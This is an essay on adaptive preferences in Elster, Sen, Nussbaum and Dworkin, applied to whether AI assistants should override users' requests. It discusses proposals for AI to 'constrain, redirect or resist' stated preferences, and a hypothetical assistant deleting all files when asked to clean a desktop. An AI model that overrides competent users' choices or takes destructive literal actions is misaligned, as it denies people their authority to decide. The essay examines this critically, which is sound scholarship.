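# Adaptive preferences and whether AI assistants should simply give users what they ask for

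## Requests, preferences and why they usually count

An adaptive preference is one that a person formed or changed because of the options, habits or pressures they live with. The idea comes mostly from the political theorist Jon Elster, who compared such preferences to the fox's opinion that the grapes it cannot reach are sour, and from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who worried about very poor people saying they were content. All three argued that what people want under such conditions is a poor guide to what is good for them. Calling a preference adaptive does not in itself mean that it is bad. Someone who comes to love the only sport their school could afford has an adaptive preference, and probably a harmless one.

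The same problem arises for AI assistants, which developers largely build to give users what they ask for. If some wants are poor guides to a person's good, an assistant that fulfils every request will sometimes do its user no good, or even help keep them in a bad situation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues against simply aligning AI with what people's clicks suggest they want, partly because preferences "may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". *Positive Alignment* (2026), a case for AI that supports human flourishing, leaves open when a system may "constrain, redirect or resist" a user's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term good.

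The opposite danger is that "adaptive" becomes a label for any preference that somebody else dislikes. An assistant with millions of users could override a great many people's preferences on that basis.

### What a user asks for and what a user wants

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, and the traveller is annoyed even though this is exactly what they asked for.

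A traveller might ask an assistant to "buy the cheapest flight" but prefer a bearable journey at a slightly higher price to a miserable one at the lowest price. The request is what the traveller said, and the preference is how they rank the options. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, has a starker example, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Hardly anyone thinks an assistant should be that literal, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a fairly clear consensus on this among technical researchers. But departing from a request's wording to serve the user's preference is a much smaller step than disregarding the preference itself, and agreement about the first does not support the second.

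The agent might have looked at the traveller's old bookings and noticed that they always paid extra to avoid a long stop. Economists call a ranking inferred from choices a revealed preference. Ellis and Huang tested how well such inference works. Their 267 subjects, all adults in the United States, chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and then made 13 more choices of the same kind. An agent given the earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones, and an agent given the written instructions predicted 71%. With only two past choices, an agent predicted as well as it did with the instructions. The instructions seem to have fallen short because of how people wrote them, since instructions that an AI wrote in the subjects' place did about as well as the choices.

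So a request can be an imperfect report of even something as simple as a taste for risk. The gap is only three points, though, and Ellis and Huang scored both agents against the subjects' own later choices. That is a good test of whether an agent knows someone's preferences, but it doesn't test whether those preferences are good for them. If a person has only ever had bad options, an agent that predicts their choices perfectly will keep choosing as though nothing better existed.

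Another problem with revealed preferences, Gabriel points out, is that many different sets of goals will fit any stretch of behaviour. The traveller, for example, may have paid for short layovers only because an employer was covering the bill. Gabriel adds that an observer can infer little from a person's choices about what they would want in situations they have rarely faced, such as emergencies.

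An informed preference is what a person would want if they knew more and reasoned well. Suppose the traveller does not know that the airport where they will wait closes at night. If they knew, they would prefer another flight. Informed preferences are appealing because they exclude mistakes without bringing in anyone else's values. But nobody can observe them, so anyone who uses them has to correct the preferences a person actually shows and decide what counts as a correction.

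The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes a case that complicates this. An orphan began training as a monk at the earliest age. He may now stay, or leave and work as a cook or a gardener at a grange. He has no conception of either job, so he stays, though his life might have gone better outside. It is hard to say how much information he would need to choose well, whether a description of gardening or a year of doing it. The entry also notes an easily missed limit on appeals to informed preferences. If well-being consists in getting what one desires, the person must actually have the desire. On that theory, giving someone a thing they would want if they knew more does them no good while they still do not want it. For the traveller, this favours mentioning the airport's hours over quietly booking a different flight.

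Finally, a person's interests are what is good for them, whether or not they would ever want it. Suppose the traveller is prone to blood clots and knows they ought to break up long flights, but does not care. A route with more stops is still in their interest. Gabriel lists health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships among the usual ingredients of well-being, and thinks disagreement about them is relatively narrow. That is plausible for the list itself, but less so when the ingredients conflict, for instance when someone gives up a good deal of autonomy for a community they love.

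Developers commonly train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that this method treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface-level preference. Some researchers would drop preferences as the target of training and, as in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), treat them only as proxies for people's values.

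### Preferences as evidence

One reason to give weight to preferences is the view that a person's well-being consists in getting what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the popularity of this view to welfare economics, since choices can be observed while pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to measure. On the simplest version of the view, satisfying an adaptive preference benefits a person just as satisfying any other preference does, so adaptive preferences pose no special problem. Few defenders hold this version, because of cases like the orphan monk.

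A more modest answer treats preferences as evidence of welfare. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes the view that satisfying a preference constitutes welfare from the view that the preference merely indicates where welfare lies. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) defend the use of preferences in economics only as evidence of welfare. They accept that false beliefs lead people to prefer what is worse for them, but claim that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them when they are looking after their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what serves them.

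In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch breaks Daniel Hausman's version of this into three conditions. People must have true beliefs about which alternatives are feasible, be competent judges of what is good for them, and choose with their own good in mind. Each condition can fail separately. Someone who drinks a beverage without knowing that it contains arsenic has a false belief about what they are choosing. Someone in a fragile state may wrongly judge that death would be good for them. A mildly hungry person who gives a sandwich to a famished stranger has made no mistake, but their choice is weak evidence about their own welfare because they were not aiming at it.

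The weight a preference has as evidence of what is good for its holder can be called its *evidential authority*. This authority is high by default, because users know their own tastes, budget and household, while an assistant usually has only a few paragraphs about them. Adaptive preferences are suspect because the circumstances behind them can undermine any of Hausman's conditions. Long deprivation can leave people with a false picture of their options or a low idea of what they deserve, and pressure can teach them to choose for somebody else's comfort.

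An observer needs some idea of what welfare is to tell whether people are good judges of their own. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it. Hersch replies that such platitudes would equally support using other evidence, such as surveys of life satisfaction, and that they do not tell us whether to follow people's preferences or the other evidence when the two conflict. This hardly matters for an assistant that sees one message from a stranger, since the message may be all the evidence there is, but it would matter a lot for an assistant with access to a user's sleep records and a year of their diary.

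### The right to decide

If people's preferences counted only as evidence of what benefits them, anyone with better evidence could decide for them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues against this view in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), an essay on patients with dementia. He asks why we let competent adults make decisions that look bad for them. On what he calls the evidentiary view, we do so because people generally know their own interests better than others do. Dworkin finds this "very far from compelling", because we also let people do things that they themselves believe to be against their interests. Many smokers agree that they would be better off not smoking, and a patient may turn down treatment they know they need so that somebody else can have it. We respect those decisions, but not because they are good evidence of what benefits the person.

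Dworkin's alternative is the integrity view. Autonomy makes each of us responsible for shaping a life according to our own character and convictions, and so lets us "lead our own lives rather than being led along them". This is why a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that doctors regard as plainly in the patient's interest. A person's *authority to decide* is their right to settle a matter in their own life, even when they choose badly.

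People can keep the authority to decide even when their preferences are poor evidence of what is good for them, as when someone chooses to smoke. Preferences can also be useful evidence after a person has lost that authority. On Dworkin's account, patients with severe dementia no longer have the right to decide against their own interests, but their preferences may still help others work out what those interests are.

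English law similarly forbids treating a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision" (*Mental Capacity Act 2005*). According to the Act's official *Explanatory Notes* (2005), someone who is able to decide therefore has a right to make irrational or eccentric decisions that others may judge to be against that person's interests.

Dworkin's test concerns a person's overall capacity to run a life by values they recognise. One doubtful preference does not show that this capacity is gone, and poverty and long habit do not normally destroy it. So finding that a preference is adaptive seems, at first, to affect only its value as evidence. But if the point of autonomy is that people live by their own values, a value instilled by fear may seem less like the person's own. This objection is serious, but its force depends largely on whether it can be made precise without also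 disqualifying the values that everybody picks up from parents and neighbours.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of what is good for people has no direct moral implications, so someone could hold a highly elitist view of the good life and still forbid all paternalism. Its *Paternalism* entry defines a paternalistic act as one that interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person acting believes it will do them good. This definition leaves some hard cases for AI assistants. An assistant interferes if it secretly does something other than what the user asked, but it does not obviously interfere if it openly declines to help, since your right to smoke does not oblige anyone to fetch your cigarettes.

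Both kinds of authority appear together in the rules people write for AI models. In *SIGMA* (2026), a code of conduct for a model describes withholding help because a person supposedly cannot handle it as "both disrespectful and usually mistaken". "Usually mistaken" is a point about evidence, while "disrespectful" concerns who gets to decide and would apply even if the model were right. Under the code, the model should make overlooked risks clear and then respect the person's choice on matters that are theirs to decide.

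Critics of deference mostly question whether requests are good evidence of what benefits the user. *Position* (2026), which argues for training assistants to promote well-being, objects to equating autonomy with "prompt-following", where an assistant complies unless a safety rule prevents it, mainly because choice guided only by self-interest does not necessarily promote well-being. That may well be true, but the smoker could accept it and still choose to smoke. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational agents should owe their users a fiduciary duty, roughly the loyalty that a trustee owes a beneficiary. It allows such an agent to act against a user's stated wishes sometimes, but describes the agent as an adviser who respects autonomy, not a moral authority.

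### The argument and five cases

The argument for looking past some requests can be put in four premises:

1. Some preferences are products of deprivation, habit or manipulation.
2. These preferences lack some of the authority that preferences usually have.
3. An AI assistant can recognise them.
4. The assistant may then do something other than satisfy them.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. Gabriel relies on it, citing Sen, when he warns that an AI that follows preferences alone could act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination". Premise 2 is ambiguous, because "authority" could mean evidential authority or authority to decide. If it means only evidential authority, the premise is fairly easy to defend and gives an assistant a reason to ask a question or mention a fact. To justify overriding a competent adult, the premise would also have to cover authority to decide, and that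 version is much harder to defend. Premise 3 is an empirical claim about what a system can learn from a conversation.

Premise 4 does not follow from the others, because a person could accept premises 1 to 3 and still think an assistant should do what its user asks. The phrase "something other than satisfy them" is also broad, covering everything from adding one sentence to a reply to silently substituting a different task.

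Five cases put pressure on different parts of the argument:

- A woman asks how to stop annoying her husband. He controls her money, and he frightens her.
- A lonely man asks a chatbot to help him decline invitations, so that he can spend the time talking to it.
- A qualified worker wants help with job applications, but only for low-paid jobs.
- A deaf person tells an assistant that they want no information about cochlear implants, surgically fitted devices that can give a sense of sound.
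- A novice nun asks for help keeping a vow of obedience.

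## Elster on wanting only what one can get

Elster used the fable of the fox and the sour grapes as the model for an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), and a slightly different version became the title chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). On his account, the fox has stopped wanting the grapes without deciding to or noticing the change. Wanting many things one cannot have is hard to bear, and a psychological mechanism relieves the discomfort by removing the wants. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. He describes the mechanism as a drive, to distinguish it from anything the fox intends, and says that it works "behind my back".

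Elster uses "adaptive" only for wants that adjust to the available options without the person intending it. Someone who came to love their school's only sport by playing it has probably learned something, and Elster treats learning as a different process.

### Other ways that wants come to fit options

A Stoic or a Buddhist may also end up wanting only what they can have, but they do it on purpose, which Elster calls character planning. People who plan their characters see that they are frustrated, understand why, and act on a desire to have different desires. Elster gives the example of a husband in a less than perfect marriage, who can make peace with it by dwelling on the faults of the women who turned him down or by cultivating the good points of the woman who accepted him. Elster associates the first with adaptation and the second with planning. He also thinks that adaptation tends to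 go too far and leave people meeker than their circumstances require. These are only tendencies, and he concedes that one generally has to look at how a want formed to tell which process produced it. Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, instead distinguishes the two by their results, arguing that planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences while sour grapes does not. A fox that scorns these grapes but still prizes others exactly like them would be incoherent in roughly this way.

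Learning changes wants too. Suppose a farm labourer moves reluctantly to the city and comes to prefer life there. Elster expects the new preference to survive a return to the farm if the labourer has learned what the city is really like, but to reverse if the labourer has merely become resigned to it. The test is imperfect because some addictions are also irreversible. Elster still thinks that social choices should rest on what people prefer once they have tried the alternatives, which is a reason to give the orphan monk a year of gardening. He adds, however, that people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would choose between town and country with more information but would have "less substance as persons".

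In precommitment, people restrict their options because of something they already want. Elster observes that some couples marry to stop themselves from leaving each other on a whim. Others stay unmarried to be sure their love does not depend on having no way out. Precommitment can also turn into adaptation. A couple may marry because they want to stay together, and thirty years later the marriage itself may be the reason they want to.

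Sour grapes can also occur without a manipulator. Elster, following the historian Paul Veyne, doubts that rulers can deliberately make their subjects content with little, even though rulers benefit when they are. He thinks the subjects adapt because permanent frustration would be intolerable for them. The same caution applies to the woman who asks how to stop annoying her husband. He may benefit from her wish to please him, but that does not show that he set out to create it. Elster's objection is simpler when someone does deliberately shape another person's wants, whether through propaganda or the design of an AI system. He condemns this outright as a violation of autonomy.

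Rationalisation changes what a person believes about a situation but not what they want. Someone who misses a promotion may decide, falsely, that their superiors fear their ability. Or they may decide that the top job is not worth having, which is a change in what they want. The fox in the fable is closer to rationalising, because it wrongly believes the grapes are sour. Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, therefore calls the title case slightly inaccurate. A fox that simply lost its desire for the grapes would be making no mistake. This matters for anyone who wants to help, because a fact can correct a false belief, but there may be no fact that contradicts a lost desire.

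Finally, some people want things because they cannot have them. Elster imagines someone who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London, and calls such preferences counteradaptive. He borrows an example from the economist von Weizsäcker in which a person obsessed with novelty comes to ruin through a series of apparent improvements. In Elster's numerical version, the person holds two goods and welcomes any change that gives them more of whichever one they have less of. They start with 1/2 of the first good and 3/2 of the second, and then accept the following changes:

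- 3/4 and 1/2
- 1/4 and 3/4
- 3/8 and 1/4

The total has fallen from 2 to 5/8, even though each change looks like a gain. Losing an obsession like this makes a person both more autonomous and better off, whereas losing an adaptive preference can make them more autonomous but less satisfied. Elster bases his argument against utilitarianism on this conflict between autonomy and satisfaction.

### The argument against utilitarianism

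The utilitarians Elster has in mind judge a state of affairs by how well it satisfies people's wants. Suppose somebody fences off the grapes. A utilitarian would count no loss to the fox, because it thinks the grapes are sour. But the fox thinks so only because it could not get them, and Elster finds it hard to see how satisfying a preference could by itself justify the allocation that helped to produce it.

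Holton adds that if people's preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so utilitarianism could not tell us what to do. *The Desire Machine*, a paper on theories of well-being, imagines neurosurgery that makes patients want everything that happens. None of their desires are frustrated, but they have no motivation to do anything and sink into lethargy. If well-being consists in satisfied desires, the surgery should be good for them, which is very hard to believe.

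Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain, but a single villager can illustrate the argument. Suppose the villager farms a small plot, has never considered doing anything else, and scores 6 out of 10 for satisfaction. Then a factory opens in a nearby town. Its workers pay more for vegetables, so the villager eats better, but the villager now wants a factory job and doesn't have one. The score falls to 4. If the factory closed, the villager would lose the extra income but keep the new wants, and the score would fall to 2.

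Elster rejects judging the villager's life by satisfaction alone. By that measure, the factory made it worse, since satisfaction fell from 6 to 4, and a government could have served the villager better by preventing the factory from opening, or could now repair the damage with a daily pill that restored the old contentment. We do not want to solve social problems, Elster writes, "by issuing vast doses of tranquillisers", and we do not want people to tranquillise themselves by adapting either. The villager has gained autonomy, because the villager's wants are no longer limited to what the village offers. Elster says only that the smallest loss of welfare cannot always count for more than the largest gain in autonomy, which leaves open whether this villager's gain is worth the two points lost.

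Comparing 6 with 4 assumes that satisfaction can be measured on the same scale before and after the change. Elster calls the view that relies on such a scale cardinal utilitarianism. Ordinal utilitarianism uses only people's rankings, and it gives no answer in this case. The villager first preferred life without the factory and now prefers life with it, and the rankings give no basis for choosing between them.

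There is some evidence that better opportunities can leave people more frustrated. *The American Soldier*, a classic 1949 study, found more frustration over promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were good. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes. Elster suggests instead that real chances of promotion released soldiers from their adaptive preferences. The finding fits both explanations, but the difference matters for his argument. If the villager is frustrated only because they wrongly think a factory job is practically certain, a utilitarian can dismiss the frustration as the result of a mistake. Elster replies that even someone who correctly believes they have a modest chance may become acutely dissatisfied. He also doubts that we should accept or reject utilitarianism on the basis of such facts. He is not fully confident in either reply and admits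 a gap in his argument.

Brian Barry, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 1983, suggested a different reply for the utilitarian. Elster seems to define satisfaction as the absence of unsatisfied wants, but a utilitarian could count satisfied wants instead. Suppose the villager once had six wants and satisfied all of them, and now has twelve and satisfies eight. The villager has four unsatisfied wants instead of none, but is better off on Barry's count because two more wants are satisfied than before. This reply is good where people's circumstances have improved. It does not work for a villager who has gained a new want and nothing else, and it implies that people could improve their lives by acquiring many trivial, easily satisfied wants.

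Barry also pointed out that hardly anyone alive in 1750 was still alive in 1850, so it is unclear whose preferences Elster is comparing. The villager example avoids this problem because it follows one person.

### Being free to do otherwise

If autonomy is worth having even when it brings some frustration, we need to know which wants are autonomous. Elster says he cannot define autonomous wants, but he gives a condition that rules out adaptation. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, is free not to do it, and knows all this, then the want cannot result from having no alternative. He builds this condition into his account of freedom, in which, other things being equal, people's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things they want to do, are free to do and are free not to do. Freedom of worship, for instance, is greater where people are also free not to worship.

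The novice nun may well meet this condition. If she can leave the convent whenever she likes, knows that she can, and has a family who would welcome her home, then her wish to obey is not adaptive in Elster's sense, however strange it looks to people who would hate to live under orders. If her family would disown her and she would have nowhere to sleep, she no longer meets the condition in any meaningful way. But this doesn't show that her wish is adaptive, because she might have chosen the convent over many good alternatives. In such cases, Elster suggests looking at a person's other wants, since people who want many things they can't have are probably not in the habit of adapting their wants. If the nun badly misses her friends and still wants to obey, that is a small reason to think her wish is her own.

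The worker who wants only low-paid jobs is a harder case. They are free to apply for better ones in the sense that nobody is stopping them, but after enough rejections they may believe that no good employer would hire them, and so not know that they are free. Elster notes that preferences can adapt to the situation as people perceive it, which may be worse than the real one. A worker who knows they could get a better job, but prefers a low-paid one because it is quiet and close to home, easily meets the condition.

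But suppose that employers really did turn the worker away from better jobs for twenty years, and stopped last spring. The worker knows this and still does not want a better job. They are now free to do otherwise, so they meet the condition, but their preference may be left over from the years when they were not free, and their current options would not show this. Elster can partly accommodate this case. He says that a want which meets the condition may still come from "other kinds of disreputable psychic mechanisms", and *The Market and the Forum* (1986) includes an unreasonable resistance to novelty among the causes that detract from autonomy. He also ends the 1982 essay by claiming that ethics needs history, because a person's present preferences do not always show how they arose.

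Elster tentatively offers a further test that compares a person's rankings under different sets of options. When the options change, a strict preference may become indifference, or the reverse, but a strict preference for x over y should not become a strict preference for y over x. If the fox liked raspberries more than strawberries before it gave up on the grapes, it should not like strawberries more afterwards.

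In one of Elster's examples, a free civilian would rather be free than be a concentration camp prisoner, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, the same person would most like to be a guard, then a free civilian, and then a prisoner. Being a guard has moved from last place to first, which violates the condition. A prisoner who became indifferent between freedom and captivity, but still preferred both to being a guard, would show what Elster calls a truly Stoic mastery of self.

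This test is precise but seems too broad. The farm labourer who tries the city and learns to prefer it has reversed a strict preference, and Elster approves of that kind of change. So a reversal alone doesn't show whether a person's preferences changed through learning or adaptation.

### How a want forms and whether it is good

Elster describes a process and does not claim that the resulting life is bad. The villager who never thought of leaving may have had a very good life. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster distinguishes how a preference forms from its content. Someone may acquire admirable desires merely by conforming to their neighbours, and Elster cannot rule out that a spiteful person might be fully autonomous.

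This makes it harder to say what is wrong with adapting. Barry, in the London Review of Books, observes that most of us come to like what we can get and stop liking what we can't, and asks why we shouldn't. Elster objects that the process is purely causal, but he accepts that every desire has causes. Barry suspects that the fox seems irrational because it deludes itself, and most people who adapt don't delude themselves. Some philosophers go further and argue that many adaptive preferences are entirely rational.

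Elster treats autonomous wants as whatever is left once we remove the wants that formed in bad ways. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this cannot explain what makes those ways bad, and tries to supply the explanation. He argues that adaptation is covert, meaning that the explanation of the want holds only as long as it is hidden from the person. Being unconscious is not enough, since few people consciously form the desire to eat or sleep. He compares adaptation to a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. Viewers who find out about the advertisements will either disown their craving or find their own reasons for wanting ice cream. Similarly, the fox cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour while admitting that its only reason is that it can't reach them.

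This fits the fox well, but it less clearly fits people who understand what happened to them. Someone might say that they stopped wanting a career in music when they realised they would never have one, and that they don't miss it. Nothing is hidden from this person, yet their wants have shrunk to fit their options. Colburn could reply that they now have reasons of their own for wanting a different life. If so, many adaptive preferences would become unobjectionable as soon as their holders understood them.

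*The Desire Machine* proposes a different remedy, based on what people want rather than how they came to want it. On this view, satisfying a desire contributes more to well-being the more its object is worth desiring. This explains why the surgery is bad for the patients, but it requires a standard of what is worth desiring that is independent of their actual desires. Elster's approach needs no such standard, so it reveals less about whether anyone's life is going well.

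Elster's argument also doesn't justify overriding anyone's adaptive preferences. He is criticizing theories of social choice, which combine everyone's preferences into one decision for the whole society. He accepts consumer sovereignty, the principle that consumers' own wants should determine what they get, for private purchases where the options differ only in how they affect the person choosing. He objects to applying this principle to citizens because their political preferences affect other people. A user who asks an assistant for help with their own job applications is much more like a consumer than a citizen.

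Even in politics, Elster does not recommend removing adaptive preferences by censorship or paternalism. He considers the objection that power-seeking people would misuse any institution set up to do this, and replies that citizens can instead change one another's preferences through public discussion.

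## Sen and Nussbaum on contentment under deprivation

Elster wanted to know what goes wrong in the mind of someone who, like the fox, stops wanting what they can't have. The economist Amartya Sen was more worried that officials would ask deprived people whether they were satisfied and, if they said yes, conclude that they needed no help.

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), Sen describes how people in lasting hardship may get used to inequality, may not know that things could change, or may have given up hoping that they will. It makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies, and to limit their desires to what seems possible because doing so saves them from serious disappointment. But anyone who judges their deprivation by their happiness or satisfied desires will then underestimate it.

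Suppose two neighbours both eat too little to stay healthy. One grew up eating well and rates her life at 3 out of 10. The other has never had more food than this and rates hers at 7. A government that helps the least satisfied people first would feed the first neighbour and might never get to the second, although they are equally hungry.

### Sen's alternative yardstick

Sen would look instead at what people are able to do or be, such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness, reading and writing, or appearing in public without shame. He calls these functionings, and a capability is a real opportunity to achieve them. The difference matters when someone turns down an opportunity. A person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat.

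This yardstick has the advantage of detecting some deprivations even if nobody complains. Sen compares ratios of women to men. India had 93 women for every 100 men at the time, and Africa had 102. Sen calculates that with Africa's ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. He makes a similar estimate of 38 million for China. These figures don't measure how much of the gap came from neglect in particular families, but they don't depend on whether women in those families said they were content.

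Capabilities are harder to add up than satisfaction scores. Sen concedes that they are diverse, that they have no common unit, and that somebody has to judge how much each one matters. He counts the ability to be happy as a capability, but objects to using happiness to measure every kind of benefit.

Sen's target is *welfarism*, the view that we can judge how good a state of affairs is from people's utility alone, which usually means their happiness or satisfied desires. Utilitarianism is the version that adds the utilities up. If an underfed person scores well on such a measure, Sen thinks the measure is flawed. His argument doesn't imply that anyone may overrule that person. A government persuaded by it could build a clinic in a village where nobody had asked for one, and the villagers would still be free to stay away.

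Sen also distinguishes a person's well-being from their agency, which covers all their goals, including those unrelated to their own good. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his Dewey Lectures of 1984, he treats these as two perspectives on a person and argues that neither can be reduced to the other. A trade unionist on hunger strike has low well-being but may be doing very well in terms of agency. So evidence that a mother is undernourished shows that her well-being is low, but does not show that she is wrong to feed her children first. The distinction does not by itself rule out paternalism, but it does mean that a choice being bad for her is not enough to show that she should not make it.

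### How low expectations can make hardship worse

Some anthropologists have doubted that personal welfare is a meaningful concept in every society. They observe that a typical woman in rural India, if asked about her own welfare, may find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family is doing. Sen accepts this observation but argues that if women get less food and medical care than men, a habit of thinking only about the family would keep that inequality going. He writes that such inequalities often survive "by making allies out of the deprived".

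He explains how this could work by adapting the mathematician John Nash's model of bargaining, in which two people both gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gains. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of their gains, each measured from what that person would have if cooperation broke down.

Suppose a wife and husband have 100 units of food to share and would each have nothing if they separated. If her share is *w* and his is *h*, then *w* + *h* = 100, and the product *w* × *h* is largest when each gets 50. Now suppose she has learned to count his welfare as part of her own interest, so that she sees her interest as 0.75*w* + 0.25*h*, while he still counts only his own share. If they bargain over their interests as they see them, the solution maximises

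(0.75*w* + 0.25*h*) × *h*

Replacing *w* with 100 − *h* turns this into (75 − 0.5*h*) × *h*, which is largest when *h* is 75. She now gets 25 units, half of what she got before. But she judges that her interest has fallen only from 50 to 37.5, so asking her in a survey how she was doing would reveal only part of the loss.

Caring about her husband's welfare hurts her because he has not learned to count hers in the same way. If he did, they would be back to 50 each.

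Sen claims only that, other things being equal, people tend to get a worse deal if they would be worse off after a breakdown, if they value their own well-being less, or if others think they contribute less to the household. He does not commit himself to Nash's formula. The woman who asks how to stop annoying her husband may be at a disadvantage in at least two of these ways, since he controls the money she would need if she left, and she seems to be thinking mostly about his comfort. Sen therefore treats people's perceptions as important causes of what happens to them, but denies that those perceptions are reliable guides to how well people are doing.

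### Nussbaum's cases

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, begins her argument with women she met in India. She discusses them in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) and at greater length in her book *Women and Human Development*.

Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. According to Nussbaum, she seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but something women had to put up with. She did not think of it as a violation of her rights. She eventually left, and now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases to the police.

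Jayamma worked at a brick kiln, where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children and did all the housework too. She did not protest either arrangement. Nussbaum thinks she had no sense that she was being wronged, although she strongly defended her own bodily integrity.

The third case is a group of severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this, and did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Then the government ran a consciousness-raising programme. By the time Nussbaum talked to them, the women were demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. When she asked what the biggest change had been, they said they were cleaner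 now.

Nussbaum uses all three cases to show that habit, fear, low expectations and injustice can deform what people want, but the women's situations differ. Vasanti knew she was being hurt. The women in Andhra Pradesh made a factual mistake about their own health. Jayamma knew what the kiln paid and, if Nussbaum is right about her, saw nothing unfair in it. A nutritionist could quickly correct the mistake about health, but it is less clear what would count as correcting Jayamma's view of her pay.

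### Between two extremes

Nussbaum sets out her own position by rejecting two others. *Subjective welfarism* treats all existing preferences as equal for political purposes and bases social choices on some way of adding them up. *Platonism* treats people's wants as basically irrelevant to what is just or good, so that a good enough argument could justify radical departures from what anyone wants. (She is not sure that Plato was a platonist in this sense.)

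Nussbaum sees something right in both welfarism and platonism. Welfarists do not want to impose alien values on people, and platonists have noticed how often power and greed shape what people want. But a welfarist would have to say that Jayamma's wages should stay as they are because she accepts them, and that the women in Andhra Pradesh did not need clean water until they started asking for it. A platonist would care too little that these women are happy with the changes and would not choose to go back.

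Nussbaum admits that hardly anyone now holds either view in its pure form. Most economists who rely on preferences correct them first, for instance by using informed preferences. She replies that any acceptable correction will contain so many values that it becomes an account of what is good for people. Suppose we ask what Jayamma would want if she understood her situation properly. If understanding it properly includes seeing that she has a right to equal pay, we have already decided that she has this right. This reply is convincing for cases like Jayamma's but weaker for the women in Andhra Pradesh, because telling someone that their water makes them ill does not obviously assume any values beyond the wish to be well.

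Nussbaum's own standard is a list of ten central capabilities:

- life of a normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, including safety from violence
- use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachment
- practical reason, meaning the ability to reflect on and plan one's own life
- affiliation with others, with a basis for self-respect
- living with concern for animals, plants and nature
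- play
- control over one's environment, both political and material

In *Philosophy in the Service of Humanity*, Nussbaum calls her list of capabilities provisional and says that a society should protect each one up to a minimum threshold. She derives the list from a philosophical argument about human functioning, but people's desires also help us find out what belongs on it. They give the list a little extra support too, since she expects that informed people would want much the same things.

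Nussbaum's list of capabilities commits her to a form of *perfectionism*, the view that some ways of living are better for people whatever they prefer, and that this may guide how we treat them. She softens it by making capability the political goal. A government must make sure everyone can get enough to eat, but it need not stop anyone from fasting. The novice nun who takes a vow of obedience could be giving up much of her independence while keeping the capability for it, provided she can leave.

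LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, points out a difficulty with looking only at capabilities. Someone may have a real opportunity but wrongly believe that it is closed to them, or believe that people like them should not take it. We would then treat their decision as a free choice that deserves respect, when it may be just the kind of preference that worried Nussbaum. Adaptive preferences can also affect a list of capabilities that a community draws up for itself, since people brought up to expect little may leave off things they think they could never have.

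### Where Nussbaum goes further than Sen

Sen declines to give a fixed list of the most important capabilities and leaves each society to choose them through public discussion, whereas Nussbaum specifies them in advance for every country.

Sen's argument in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* is about how to judge how well people are doing. Nussbaum shares that aim, but her main one is more demanding. She wants to justify basic political principles that a country could write into its constitution. She thinks the argument about well-being supports the one about principles, because if we cannot even judge how people are doing from their preferences, we can hardly use those preferences to decide what a constitution should guarantee.

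For adaptive preferences, the most important difference between Sen and Nussbaum is what they criticise. Sen mainly argues that contentment misleads the person who measures it. Nussbaum argues that something is wrong with the preference to put up with abuse, and even with failing to see oneself as a citizen with equal rights. The difference is not enormous, since Sen also writes that deprived people may become accomplices in an unequal order. But someone could accept all of Sen's argument and still think Vasanti's preferences were perfectly sensible given what she knew. That view is much harder to reconcile with Nussbaum's argument.

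Even so, Nussbaum concludes only that such a preference should not have the same role in social policy as the preference to defend one's bodily integrity. A constitution that guarantees protection from violence lets Vasanti seek help without requiring her to leave her husband. Nussbaum's argument does not justify a neighbour or an AI assistant arranging her departure without her knowledge.

The list also leaves many practical questions open. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, the philosopher Harriet Baber (2017) asks what counts as a life of normal length. Someone in a rich country may think of 85 years, which is very long by historical standards, and the list does not settle whether to spend scarce money on reaching that age or on helping people elsewhere who die much younger. Concern for nature raises a similar problem. Nature lovers want national parks, but a farmer may not be able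 to afford to tolerate the predators that live in them.

### Do people in hardship report less than they suffer?

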